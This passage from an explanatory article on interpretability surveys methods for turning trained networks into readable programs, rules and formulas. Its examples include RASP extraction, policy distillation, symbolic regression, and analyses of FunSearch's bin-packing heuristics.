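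Copying takes two rounds of attention. The network reads a list with no repeated symbols, such as 7 2 9 4, followed by a separator, and then has to write the list again. For each position, the first `select` picks the position just before it, and the program labels each symbol with the one that preceded it. In this list, 9 gets the label 2, and 4 gets the label 9. The second `select` picks the position whose label equals the current symbol. If the network has just written 2, the program finds the position labelled 2 and outputs the 9 there. Special entries in the tables make it begin with the first symbol, and a constant preference for the end marker makes it stop when nothing else has a high score.

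Researchers had already found this arrangement in language models, where they call it an induction head. It is easy to see from the program that the method can fail when a symbol repeats. In the list 7 2 7 4, both 2 and 4 would get the label 7, so the labels wouldn't determine which symbol to write after a 7. For lists in which single symbols may repeat but no pair does, the extracted programs match on the last two symbols. Huang and colleagues also trained transformers to copy strings with unrestricted repetition. Even the best of these transformers failed completely on longer strings, and the extraction failed too.

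### The link with longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained all their networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150, to check a conjecture from earlier theoretical work that links short RASP programs to length generalisation. Length generalisation is the ability to give correct answers on inputs longer than any seen in training. The conjecture is plausible because a short program like the letter count works the same way on 20 letters as on 150. A network that had learned a separate trick for each range of lengths would have no trick for inputs longer than 50 symbols.

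For each task, the network that generalised best was kept. In 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks it handled the longer inputs well, and the method extracted a program for all 8. Both generalisation and extraction failed for unrestricted copying, binary addition and parity (deciding whether the number of ones is even). MIPS had the opposite results on parity and majority, since it could extract parity from recurrent networks but not majority. The kind of network therefore matters as well as the task. A recurrent network needs only two states for parity, while a transformer can compute majority almost entirely by averaging.

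The researchers also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as "no three zeros in a row". At each step, the network had to list the symbols that could come next. The method extracted programs from nine of the 14 networks that generalised and from none of the three that did not.

One of the nine handles brackets nested at most four deep. Its program works with shares, as the letter count does, so it doesn't count open brackets directly. Instead, it uses the start marker, which occurs exactly once, so its share equals that of one symbol. The program allows another opening bracket as long as the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share.

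### No short program, or a missed one?

Huang and colleagues argue that a network probably contains no short RASP program if it fails on longer inputs, so they treat the failed extractions as a finding about transformers. But a method that often missed programs that were present would produce the same failures.

Some of their checks support their reading. Most of the failed extractions failed when the team replaced the divisors in layer normalisation with constants, so they tried pruning with the original normalisation left in place. Most of those networks still needed a large share of their connections to reproduce their own behaviour, so they weren't computing a compact procedure that the normalisation step had merely obscured.

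A faithful program has to match a network's errors on long inputs too, so Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs, and required a match only up to length 50. They could then extract programs from three of the six. Those three evidently did contain a short program for the lengths they were trained on, and only the requirement to match their errors had prevented its extraction. For the other three, the extracted programs still matched the network on almost no inputs, which is better evidence that those networks contained no such program.

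The method also failed on five formal languages that the networks had mastered at every length tested. Theory predicts that a closely related dialect of RASP cannot express one of the five, so that failure fits the researchers' interpretation. The failure on brackets nested up to 3 deep is harder to explain, because the network had scored 100 per cent and the method found programs for depths 2, 4 and 12. Changing the four in the program above to a three gives a short procedure for depth 3, so either this network did something else or the method missed what it did.

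Results from repeated training point the same way. For each algorithmic task, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights:

| Task | Generalised to longer inputs | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of two symbols | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 |
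| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

Generalisation and extraction mostly go together, but there are exceptions. Two of the networks for interleaved majorities yielded programs without generalising, and three of the networks for copying lists without a repeated pair generalised but yielded no program. In the counting row, nine of the ten networks failed on both measures, so the headline result depends heavily on choosing the best network.

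A network that fails on longer inputs is therefore much less likely to yield a program, but a failed extraction doesn't prove that the network contains no program. Running the method on networks from a compiler like Lindner and colleagues' could measure how often it misses a program, since each of these networks contains one by construction. Other teams have recovered programs from compiled networks with other methods. Compiled networks are probably easier to read than trained ones, though, so the miss rate on them would only put a lower limit on the rate for trained networks.

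### Known answers

People already knew how to solve all of these tasks. MIPS rediscovered column addition, and the extracted copying program was the one theorists had already proposed. These experiments show only that software can recover a known algorithm from some trained networks. Michaud and colleagues mention the "potential to discover entirely new algorithms", but their 62 tasks could not test it.

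Because Huang and colleagues already knew the answers, they could stock their library with primitives they expected to need and recognise a familiar method in a heat map. They were less sure when a network did something less familiar. One program for the interleaved majorities contains a second set of averages that enters the scores with the opposite sign and about half the strength. They write that it might act as a kind of correction. In a program for a problem nobody had solved, much more of the code could be this hard to interpret.

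### Networks built to be read

Researchers can restrict a network in advance so that it will be easy to read, instead of extracting a program from an ordinary network. However, the restricted network may do its task less well.

*Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) takes this approach furthest. In a Transformer Program, each component may read only certain named variables, such as a symbol or a count, and must choose one instead of blending several. Training by small adjustments can't handle all-or-nothing choices directly, so it starts with blends and gradually shifts the weight until one option has nearly all of it. Software then converts the finished network into Python. The paper claims "reasonable performance" relative to standard transformers of comparable size.

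Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, tested that performance more strictly. Earlier evaluations had measured the share of individual output symbols that were right, and Lee and colleagues also measured the share of complete answers. On sorting, their best network got everything right on both measures. On putting the values in a list in order of frequency, the best network got 83 per cent of symbols right but only 16 per cent of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75 per cent and under 3 per cent.

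Much of the loss comes from the sharpening. During a later training run with different examples, an addition network still made of blends got 90.5 per cent of sums completely right, but the Python program extracted from it at that point got only 14 per cent. Training to the end brought the network to 56 per cent, and Lee and colleagues' best recipe reached 76 per cent. On another task, all five of their networks scored above 99.8 per cent while they still used blends, but only one had a perfect score in its final form.

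The readable code helped Lee and colleagues find errors. One program, which labels each number in a list with how often it occurs, scored perfectly on a random test sample but answered six when given seven copies of 4. The code showed that it had counted the seven copies correctly but had no label "7" to output, because no training example had needed one. Lee and colleagues retrained five networks with more examples of large counts, and each then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly. Their two programs for frequency ranking, each more than 2,000 lines long, were much harder to follow. The researchers could explain particular errors but did not recover the full algorithm.

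A less drastic restriction is to force most of a network's weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, compares such networks with ordinary ones that predict text about equally well. For simple tasks, the circuit, meaning the part of the network sufficient for the task, was about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance collapsed. Someone still has to work out what a circuit's parts do before it can be turned into a program. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary networks.

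The 16-fold figure compares networks that already perform equally well, so it leaves out the extra size or training that a network with most of its weights missing presumably needs to reach the same performance. The 2026 follow-up describes sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability". The OpenAI paper also describes a way to link a sparse network to an existing ordinary one, using simple conversions between their internal values, so that layers from both can work together. If this works at scale, people could study the sparse network and keep using the ordinary one.

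Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, start with a known algorithm instead. In their example, recognising textures in images, they use the scattering transform, which measures how strongly an image varies at different scales and in different directions, and averages the results. They set a network's initial weights so that it carries out exactly this method, then train it on real images while limiting how far the weights can move.

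The researchers say the trained network then "roughly retains" the original interpretation. They also prove that, under certain conditions, their bound on the gap between its error on training images and its error on new ones grows in proportion to how far the weights may move. This is a statistical reason to keep that distance short. But they don't expect the initial network to compete with modern trained ones, and they assume that a good classifier lies close to it. If the best one lies further away, a researcher has to accept either lower accuracy or a description that no longer fits the network well.

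## Can behaviour alone be distilled into a formula or rules?

In distillation, a researcher feeds inputs to a finished network, records the outputs, and fits something simpler to the record, such as a set of rules or a formula. The network is called the teacher and the simpler object is called the student. Unlike the methods described so far, distillation doesn't need access to the network's weights or control over its design.

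Most versions look for the student *S* that makes this total as small as possible:

(1/*N*) Σ *d*(*T*(*x*), *S*(*x*)) + λ · size(*S*)

The sum runs over *N* recorded inputs *x*. *T*(*x*) is the teacher's output, and *d* measures how far the student's output is from it. For a yes-or-no decision, *d* can be 0 when the two agree and 1 when they don't, so the first term is one minus the fidelity. The student's size might be the number of branches in a tree or symbols in a formula, and λ sets how much fidelity the researcher will give up for a smaller student. The total doesn't include the correct answers.

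### Trees and rules

A decision tree tests one input at a time, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140, until it reaches an answer. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which grows such a tree by querying a network. Craven's doctoral thesis (1996) treated extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network labels the examples. Each split in a tree divides the real data further, so deep branches have few real cases left to learn from, but a network can label as many invented cases as a branch needs. Craven and Shavlik reported that their trees had high fidelity to the networks and were still accurate and comprehensible.

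Policies are harder to distil because the student's own actions determine which situations it meets next. A tree that copies a game-playing network almost perfectly will still eventually make a mistake, which can lead to a position that the network would never have reached and that is therefore missing from the recorded data. An older method, DAGGER, addresses this problem. It lets the current student act, labels each situation that comes up with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these examples to the data and fits a new student.

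*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) builds on DAGGER with a method called VIPER, which also considers what a mistake would cost. As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes it, VIPER gives each situation *s* the weight

*V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the reward the teacher expects from *s* onwards, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward it expects if it first takes action *a*, and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose a program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the pole is upright, a push to the left might be worth 100 and a push to the right 99, so the weight is 1. If the pole is about to fall, the two might be worth 100 and 2, so the weight is 98. VIPER then draws the second situation 98 times as often when it fits the next tree.

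VIPER's trees were about a tenth of the size of DAGGER's and earned a perfect reward in each of the paper's case studies. An earlier method that trained trees directly, without a network as teacher, had failed even at balancing the pole. So a small tree could represent a good policy, but the researchers needed a network to find it. The trees could probably be smaller, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER doesn't reach the best trade-off between size and performance. VIPER's trees were mainly for software to verify, while a later method, AI-Interpret, distils policies into flowcharts for people to follow.

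### Students that beat their teacher

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) distils networks into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, predict this class". Its program keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and alters them at random for 200 generations, and favours those that agree with the network most often. In some runs it also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. It keeps a range of rule sets with different trade-offs between agreement and length, instead of fixing λ in advance.

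The researchers used three medical data sets and small networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. In one set-up, they trained the networks on the middle 80 per cent of the data and kept the cases with extreme values for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on these extreme cases, averaged over ten runs, for the rule sets that evolved under pressure to be short.

| Data set | Conditions | Network, typical cases | Rules, typical cases | Network, extreme cases | Rules, extreme cases |
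|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 92.5 |
| Heart disease | 7 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 77.7 | 84.8 |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

Without that pressure, the rule sets had between 39 and 132 conditions on average and were no more accurate overall.

Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules capture general principles, whereas the networks also fit noise. That is plausible for the extreme cases, where the rules beat the network in seven of nine comparisons across three ways of dividing the data. But the rules can only be more accurate than the network on cases where the two disagree. On the extreme breast-cancer cases, the rules are more accurate by 16.6 percentage points, so they must have contradicted the network on at least that share of them. The rules would therefore be useful to a hospital that wanted better predictions, but would mislead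 one that wanted to know how its network treats unusual patients.

Kodavanti and colleagues don't report fidelity separately from accuracy. On the typical breast-cancer cases the two are equal because the network made no mistakes, so the rules agreed with it about 95 per cent of the time. Some gap between rules and network is normal because, as Leandro (2026) points out in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, a neuron's weighted sum doesn't generally correspond to any combination of true-or-false statements. His method avoids the approximation by pushing weights towards −1, 0 or 1 during training, so that suitable neurons carry out an exact operation in a logic with degrees of truth. This requires control over the training, which distillation was meant to make unnecessary.

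It is also unclear how much the network contributed to the rules. Kodavanti and colleagues evolved other rule sets directly from the true labels, without the network. When accuracy was the only goal, the rules distilled from the network did better in 15 of 18 comparisons. When the program also rewarded brevity, they did better in only 8 of 18. The researchers think the network helps by smoothing out errors in the data, but limiting the rules' length seems to do this about as well. The short rules may therefore describe the patients more than the network. A rule set with one or two conditions can hardly reproduce the workings of a network with dozens of neurons, even if it predicts well.

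In a final experiment, the researchers pretended the original data was lost. They drew random values within each input's range and had the network label the results. The new rules were less accurate than those distilled from real cases. For networks trained on the middle 90 per cent, for instance, accuracy on typical breast-cancer cases fell from 93.8 to 88.3 per cent. Many random combinations of values describe patients who could not exist. The network's answers for these patients are mostly arbitrary, and some of the rules' few conditions go toward reproducing those answers.

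### Writing out a learned update rule

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) distilled by hand a network that was part of a reinforcement-learning algorithm and controlled how far a policy could change in one update.

Such algorithms let the current policy act for a while and then estimate an advantage *A* for each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely and the others less likely. Because the estimates are noisy, large changes are risky. Let *r* be the action's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm then tries to increase

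*rA* − *f*(*r*, *A*),

where *f* is a penalty called the drift function. The penalty must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero at *r* = 1, where nothing has changed. Earlier theoretical work had proved that, in an idealised setting, any drift function that meets these conditions leads to steady improvement and eventually to an optimal policy.

PPO, a standard human-designed algorithm, belongs to this family. Its drift function cancels any further gain once *r* has moved a set distance in the favoured direction, for example above 1.2 for a good action or below 0.8 for a bad one. Past that point, the algorithm stops pushing the probability either way.

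Lu and colleagues replaced PPO's drift function with a network of 128 hidden neurons that started out close to it. They made random variants of the network, used each one to train a simulated walking robot called Ant from scratch, and shifted the weights towards the variants whose robots ended up with more reward. After about 700 rounds, they had a new algorithm, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO). It beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots they tried, although they had trained it only on Ant.

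To find out what LPO did differently, they mapped its behaviour rather than looking inside the network. The network's inputs all derive from *r* and *A*, so a two-dimensional map could show its whole behaviour. At each point they plotted the slope of *rA* − *f* with respect to *r*, which is positive where the algorithm pushes an action's probability up and negative where it pushes it down.

The map differed from PPO's in two main places. When a bad action had already become much less likely, PPO does not push its probability either way, but LPO pushed it back up to a moderate level, so the policy kept trying actions that looked poor for the moment. Lu and colleagues call this rollback. When a good action had already become more likely, LPO kept pushing its probability beyond PPO's limit, but more and more weakly, and eventually stopped responding to the most extreme advantage estimates, which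 may be errors. They call this cautious optimism.

They then wrote down a formula with both features:

*f*(*r*, *A*) = ReLU((*r* − 1)*A* − 2 tanh((*r* − 1)*A*/2)) if *A* ≥ 0

*f*(*r*, *A*) = ReLU(*A* log *r* − 0.6 tanh(*A* log *r*/0.6)) if *A* < 0

The function tanh is almost the same as its input near zero and levels off at 1 or −1, so the penalty is tiny for small changes and grows for large ones. ReLU again turns negative values into zero. Using this formula in place of the network gives Discovered Policy Optimisation, or DPO. Working out the slope at a few points shows both features, with PPO's limits set at 0.8 and 1.2:

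| Advantage *A* | Ratio *r* | Push under PPO | Push under DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | +1 | +1.00 |
| +1 | 2 | 0 | +0.79 |
| +4 | 2 | 0 | +0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.34 |

Once an action has doubled in probability, an advantage of 4 produces a weaker push than an advantage of 1, which reflects the formula's caution about extreme estimates. The change of sign in the last two rows is rollback. For an advantage of −1, the formula lets an action's probability fall to about 56 per cent of its old value and resists any further fall.

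Lu and colleagues compared the three algorithms over ten runs per task, without retuning any settings for LPO or DPO on the simulated robots. DPO matched LPO and outperformed PPO, so two lines of mathematics had replaced the network with no visible loss in performance. The researchers warn that both new algorithms might be overfitted to details of the PPO program they started from.

The formula matched the network in reward, but it omitted sharp spikes that appeared in LPO's map near *r* = 1. The researchers tried adding the spikes, found that performance didn't improve, and left them out as probable side effects of the network's design. This made sense because they were looking for a good algorithm, but someone who wanted to predict LPO's every update would have had to keep the spikes.

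### Letting software write the formula

Symbolic regression can automate the last step. PySR, a widely used program for it, represents each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants, then mutates, recombines and selects formulas much as NeuroRule does with rules. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), Goldie, Wang and colleagues used PySR on several learned parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms, including a drift function like LPO's. They compared the formulas with the original networks, copies distilled into other networks, and code that a language model had proposed.

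The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, started from a human-designed algorithm and generated at most a few dozen changes to it, based on how earlier changes had scored. Searching for algorithms directly as code in this way is an alternative to distillation and involves no translation.

The number of inputs made the biggest difference to the formulas:

| Learned component | Inputs | PySR formula | Language model's code |
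|---|---|---|---|
| Drift function | 2 | Similar to the network | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser | 8 | Struggled | Best overall |
| OPEN, a richer optimiser | 20 | Failed | Failed |

Goldie and colleagues didn't try to find formulas for two components with memory: a learned rule for updating policies and a version of OPEN, an optimiser that decides how far to shift each weight during training. Each has about 20 inputs, so taking the last 20 steps into account would have meant more than 380 variables. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the team considered the search hopeless.

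One of the failed formulas shows what went wrong. With its constants combined, the formula for OPEN trained on Ant comes to

shift = −0.00041 − 0.00014 × noise × *c*,

where *c* always lies between 0.76 and 1. It moves every weight by nearly the same tiny amount in the same direction. It ignores the gradient, the signal that tells an optimiser which direction reduces the error. PySR could have used up to 60 symbols, so the size limit didn't force this result. The search settled on something close to a constant because it found nothing better among so many variables.

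Even the successful formulas were hard to understand. The formula for the drift function trained on Ant, for example, contains `abs((-0.80) ** 2) / abs(0.50)`, a roundabout way of writing 1.28. A reader has to do some algebra to see that the whole formula is roughly the square of log *r*, scaled by an amount that depends on *A* and *r*. Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of the networks as bad, the formulas as medium and the language model's code as good, partly because the model explained its proposals in plain words. These ratings are their own judgements, not the results of tests on readers. They chose the best-fitting formula each time because PySR's usual compromise between fit and length gave worse results in training. A stronger preference for short formulas might have produced something more like DPO, with some loss of reward.

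The comparison also tests the suggestion from earlier work that formulas generalise better than networks. For the drift function, all the distilled versions, including the formula, often did slightly better than the original on new tasks. But copying the network into another of the same size gave similar gains and was more dependable for OPEN, which has 20 inputs. Copying itself seems to remove some of the teacher's quirks, whether or not people can read the copy. Goldie and colleagues conclude that symbolic distillation is unlikely to improve performance. They trained each component only once per setting, so luck may have affected the rankings. Newer language models would probably handle OPEN's 20 inputs better than o3-mini did.

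### Choosing from known quantities

Another way to keep a translation readable is to build it only from quantities that experts already use. Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, tried this on jets, the narrow sprays of particles produced by collisions in a particle accelerator. A fast W boson typically produces a jet with two clumps of energy, while ordinary jets usually have one. Physicists had six standard measurements for telling them apart. Given one jet of each kind, a small network that combined the six measurements gave the W jet the higher score 95.04 per cent of the time. A larger network that used the raw image of the jet did so 95.31 per cent of the time, and the physicists wanted to know what information accounted for the improvement.

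To compare a measurement with the network, they used pairs of jets, one of each kind. If the network scores the W jet higher than the ordinary jet and the measurement does too, the two agree on that pair. If *f* and *g* are the two scores and *x* and *x*′ the two jets, they agree when

(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)) × (*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)) > 0.

Average decision ordering is the share of pairs that the network's score and another score rank in the same order. Only the order matters, so the two scores can use different scales, such as 0 to 1 and 0 to 500. This measure is a form of fidelity because it counts agreement with the network.

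The search starts by collecting the pairs that the network and the current measurements order differently. It picks the candidate measurement that agrees with the network most often on those pairs. Then it trains a new small network on the enlarged set of measurements, collects the remaining disagreements, and repeats. The 7,545 candidates came from a family that *Energy flow polynomials* (2017) introduced. Each one multiplies the energies of several particles by the angles between them and adds up the results.

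A single extra measurement brought the score to 95.28 per cent, which closes the gap to within the margin of error. It was

Σ *z*ₐ² *z*_b² *z*_c² *z*_d² √(θ_ab θ_bc θ_ac θ_ad),

where each *z* is a share of the jet's momentum, each θ is the angle between two parts of the jet, and the sum covers all choices of four parts. The squares emphasise the most energetic parts. Because *a*, *b* and *c* are all linked by angles, a term is zero unless they lie in three different directions, so the measurement detects departures from the two-clump pattern. Faucett and colleagues say that physicists had overlooked measurements of this kind.

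Still, this probably isn't the one thing the network had learned to use. The number of particles in the jet ranked third and raised the score almost as much, to 95.25 per cent. The seventh measurement also improved accuracy but not fidelity, as the average decision ordering stayed at 97.1 per cent. The seven measurements together performed as well as the network but still ordered about 3 per cent of pairs differently.

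The network did help guide the search. Starting again from only a jet's mass and momentum, the search needed seven polynomials to match the network's accuracy. When the researchers had it fix wrong answers instead of disagreements with the network, it stalled just below 95.1 per cent. Some W jets look exactly like ordinary jets, so no measurement can rank such a pair correctly, and a search that focuses on errors wastes effort on these pairs. A good network gets the same pairs wrong, so a search that follows the network ignores them.

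The result is only partly a translation, because it identifies the important measurements but another network, with three layers of 300 neurons, combines them. *Energy flow polynomials* proposed adding the polynomials together with fixed coefficients, which physicists can interpret one by one.

### What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

This kind of search can only find measurements that are on its list. Faucett and colleagues found the new measurement because they had added versions that square the energies to the standard family, which uses plain energies. Among the standard versions, the best addition reached only 95.07 per cent. The search also couldn't have found four of the six measurements that physicists already used, because those are ratios of polynomials and it tries polynomials one at a time. The researchers know of no way to automate the choice of list, and doubt that anyone should,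 because the list gives the result its physical meaning.

Distillation can fail badly in Nim if the vocabulary is unsuitable. Suppose we distil the table of 512 three-heap positions into a decision tree that can only test whether a heap is larger than some number. Changing one heap in a lost position always gives a won position, so no two lost positions can share a branch, and a faithful tree needs at least 64 branches for the lost positions alone. A tree with no tests that labels every position won is already right 87.5 per cent of the time, and each lost position added to it raises fidelity by only 0.2 percentage points. Unless λ is very small, distillation will produce this useless tree. If the vocabulary includes XOR, a single short rule classifies every position correctly.

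Someone who had never heard of XOR would see only that fidelity stays low unless the tree becomes very large. That could mean that the vocabulary lacks a necessary term, or that the teacher does something complicated. Faucett and colleagues give the same two explanations for a search that fails to match its network, and it is often impossible to tell from outputs alone which one is correct.

Lu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by looking at the map before they chose any symbols. They saw that the push changed direction, then looked for functions that did the same. But they could call the pattern rollback only because an earlier paper on PPO had described the idea. They could also see the network's entire behaviour in one picture, which nobody can do for an optimiser with 20 inputs.

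## Is an algorithm understandable because it is written as code?

People can already read the output of a search that writes programs, so it seems to need no translation. Goldie and colleagues rated a language model's code as easier to interpret than a network or a fitted formula, but this was their own judgement. Better evidence comes from a few short bin-packing programs, which other researchers have tried to explain line by line.

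### How a language model searches for programs

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, made this kind of search well known. Its user writes a function that scores any proposed program, and a skeleton program that leaves one part open. For bin packing, the skeleton puts each item into the bin with the highest priority, and FunSearch looks for the function that sets the priorities. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe a loop of three steps:

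1. Pick two earlier programs from a database, favouring high-scoring and short ones.
2. Paste them into a prompt, worse one first, and have a language model write the next version.
3. Run the new program on test problems. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or gives invalid output, and otherwise store it with its score.

The database consists of separate "islands", so that one mediocre idea can't spread through the whole search. Every four hours, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. The published results took around a million samples from the language model.

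*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that can rewrite entire source files instead of a single function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the basic cycle is the same, with a language model altering the better programs and an evaluator scoring the results. In *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs*, Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) also retrain the language model during the search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. These last two papers compare systems by their programs' scores, which don't measure whether anyone can follow the programs.

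The search still depends on people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that scientists working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, and that search also begins with instructions from an expert.

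Romera-Paredes and colleagues claim that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. This is a low bar, because one of their programs generates a set of more than 200,000 vectors in a few lines, and almost anyone would rather read the program than the vectors. Google DeepMind (2023) went further in its announcement, describing "programs that reveal how its solutions are constructed". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that someone who studies one of the programs can understand it well enough to predict what it does and adapt it.

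### Reading c12

In online bin packing, each item must go into a bin before the next one arrives, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. Three standard heuristics are FirstFit, which uses the first bin with room; BestFit, which uses the fullest bin with room; and WorstFit, which uses the emptiest bin already in use.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, examined the best programs that FunSearch had found for this problem. The one they call c12 is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. It is a list of eleven branches that score a bin by the space that would remain after adding the item:

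| Space left over | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives when three bins have 64, 75 and 90 units free. The item would leave 4, 15 or 30 units free, so the bins score 2, 0.97 and 0.99. It goes into the bin with 64 free, as it would under BestFit. Without that bin, c12 would pick the one with 90 free, while BestFit would pick the one with 75. An empty bin would also score 0.99, but ties go to the bin that comes first in the list, so c12 wouldn't open a new bin here.

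The choice helps because no item is smaller than 20. BestFit would leave a gap of 15, which is too small for any item. By using the bin with 90 free, c12 leaves a gap of 30, which could still fit an item of 20 to 30. The bin with 75 free also stays available. An item between 68 and 75 would nearly fill it, and about one item in ten is that size.

This strategy keeps more bins partly filled until suitable items arrive, so it needs a long stream of items. Herrmann and Pallez found that c12 used about 2 per cent fewer bins than BestFit on sequences of 500 items, but did worse on average on sequences of fewer than 90.

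The code also contains unnecessary branches. Its scores rise from 0.9 to 0.98 as the gap grows from 8 to 21, but c12 never leaves a gap in that range because an empty bin is always available and scores 0.99. Herrmann and Pallez point out that five of the eleven branches could be removed without changing any decision. They also replaced the remaining branches with a simpler procedure that uses BestFit if the gap would be below 7 and otherwise uses FirstFit among bins where the gap would be above 21. This used exactly as many bins as c12 on 68.8 per cent of test sequences, and the difference was always less than two bins.

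So c12 is reasonably good evidence that readable code helps. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already noticed that several of their programs used the fullest bin only when the fit was very tight, and explained that this avoids small gaps that are unlikely to be filled.

### Where reading stopped helping

FunSearch's best program for another set of problems, which Herrmann and Pallez call c14, is much shorter. The bins hold 100 units, and the item sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which here means that they cluster around 40 and are rarely very small. It goes through a list of all the bins that have room for the item. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free, its three working lines do the following:

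1. Give the bin the score (*b* − 100)²/*s* + *b*²/*s*² + *b*²/*s*³, where 100 is the free space in an empty bin.
2. Reverse the sign of the score if *b* is larger than *s*.
3. Subtract the score that the previous bin in the list had after line 2. The first bin keeps its score.

The first line generally gives fuller bins higher numbers. The second line makes every number negative except those for bins that the item would fill exactly. If the program ended there, it would use an exact fit when one existed and otherwise open a new bin. That rule would be easy to understand, but it would pack items very badly.

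The third line makes the result depend on the order of the list. A bin's place in the list has no obvious connection with how well an item fits, yet it can decide where the item goes. Take an item of size 40, two open bins with 70 and 45 units free, and an empty bin after them:

| Free space, in list order | Scores after line 2 | Final scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 45, 100 | −25.6, −76.9, −6.4 | −25.6, −51.3, 70.5 | The empty bin |
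| 45, 70, 100 | −76.9, −25.6, −6.4 | −76.9, 51.3, 19.2 | The bin with 70 free |

The bins and the item are the same in both rows, but swapping two bins changes the decision. Herrmann and Pallez say that at this line they could no longer interpret the program from its code alone.

They turned to experiments instead. Judging by the formula, a bin would score well if it was fairly empty or if the bin before it was fairly full, so they compared c14 with WorstFit on 50,000 items, one decision at a time. When neither opened a new bin, the two algorithms usually chose the same one. The main difference was that c14 often opened a new bin even though an existing one had room.

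The researchers then looked at only those cases and recorded how much space WorstFit's choice would have left. It was mostly less than about 20 units. They therefore described c14 in three steps: use an exact fit if there is one, otherwise use WorstFit among bins where more than 20 units would remain, and otherwise open a new bin.

The number 20 appears nowhere in the code, and the description does not fit c14 perfectly. In the example above, the description picks the bin with 70 free in both rows, and Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that the differences are not negligible. They tried several sets of experiments and published only the successful ones. They think a complete black box would have required the same kind of work. In effect, they distilled c14 from its behaviour, much as Lu and colleagues distilled a network from a map of its outputs.

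Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter test than Romera-Paredes and colleagues. They ask whether someone reading the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. A person might understand every decision a program makes and still not know how those decisions add up over thousands of items, so failing this test doesn't prove the code can't be understood. But c14 also does badly on the easier test of predicting where it will put the next item, because a reader has to work out every bin's score first.

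Adding a description in words doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Evolution of Heuristics, a 2024 system by Liu and colleagues, evolves a plain-language idea alongside each program. Herrmann and Pallez write its packing rule for an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units free as

*b* / ((*e*^(*b*−*s*) + 0.7) *e*^(*b*−*s*)) + (1 − (*b* − *s*)/*b*) √(*b* − *s*) + (0.5 if *b* > 4*s*).

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) describes the heuristic as a combination of a utilisation ratio, a "dynamic adjustment" and an exponentially decaying factor. Each phrase matches part of the formula, but a reader can't learn from them which bin the item goes into or why that choice uses fewer bins.

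### A rule with two numbers

Herrmann and Pallez concluded that c12, c14 and the Evolution of Heuristics program all rely on the same principle, and they turned it into a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. If the item would leave no more than *a* units in some bin, use the fullest such bin.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins where it would leave at least *b* units, and choose among them by FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit.
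3. If there are none, open a new bin.

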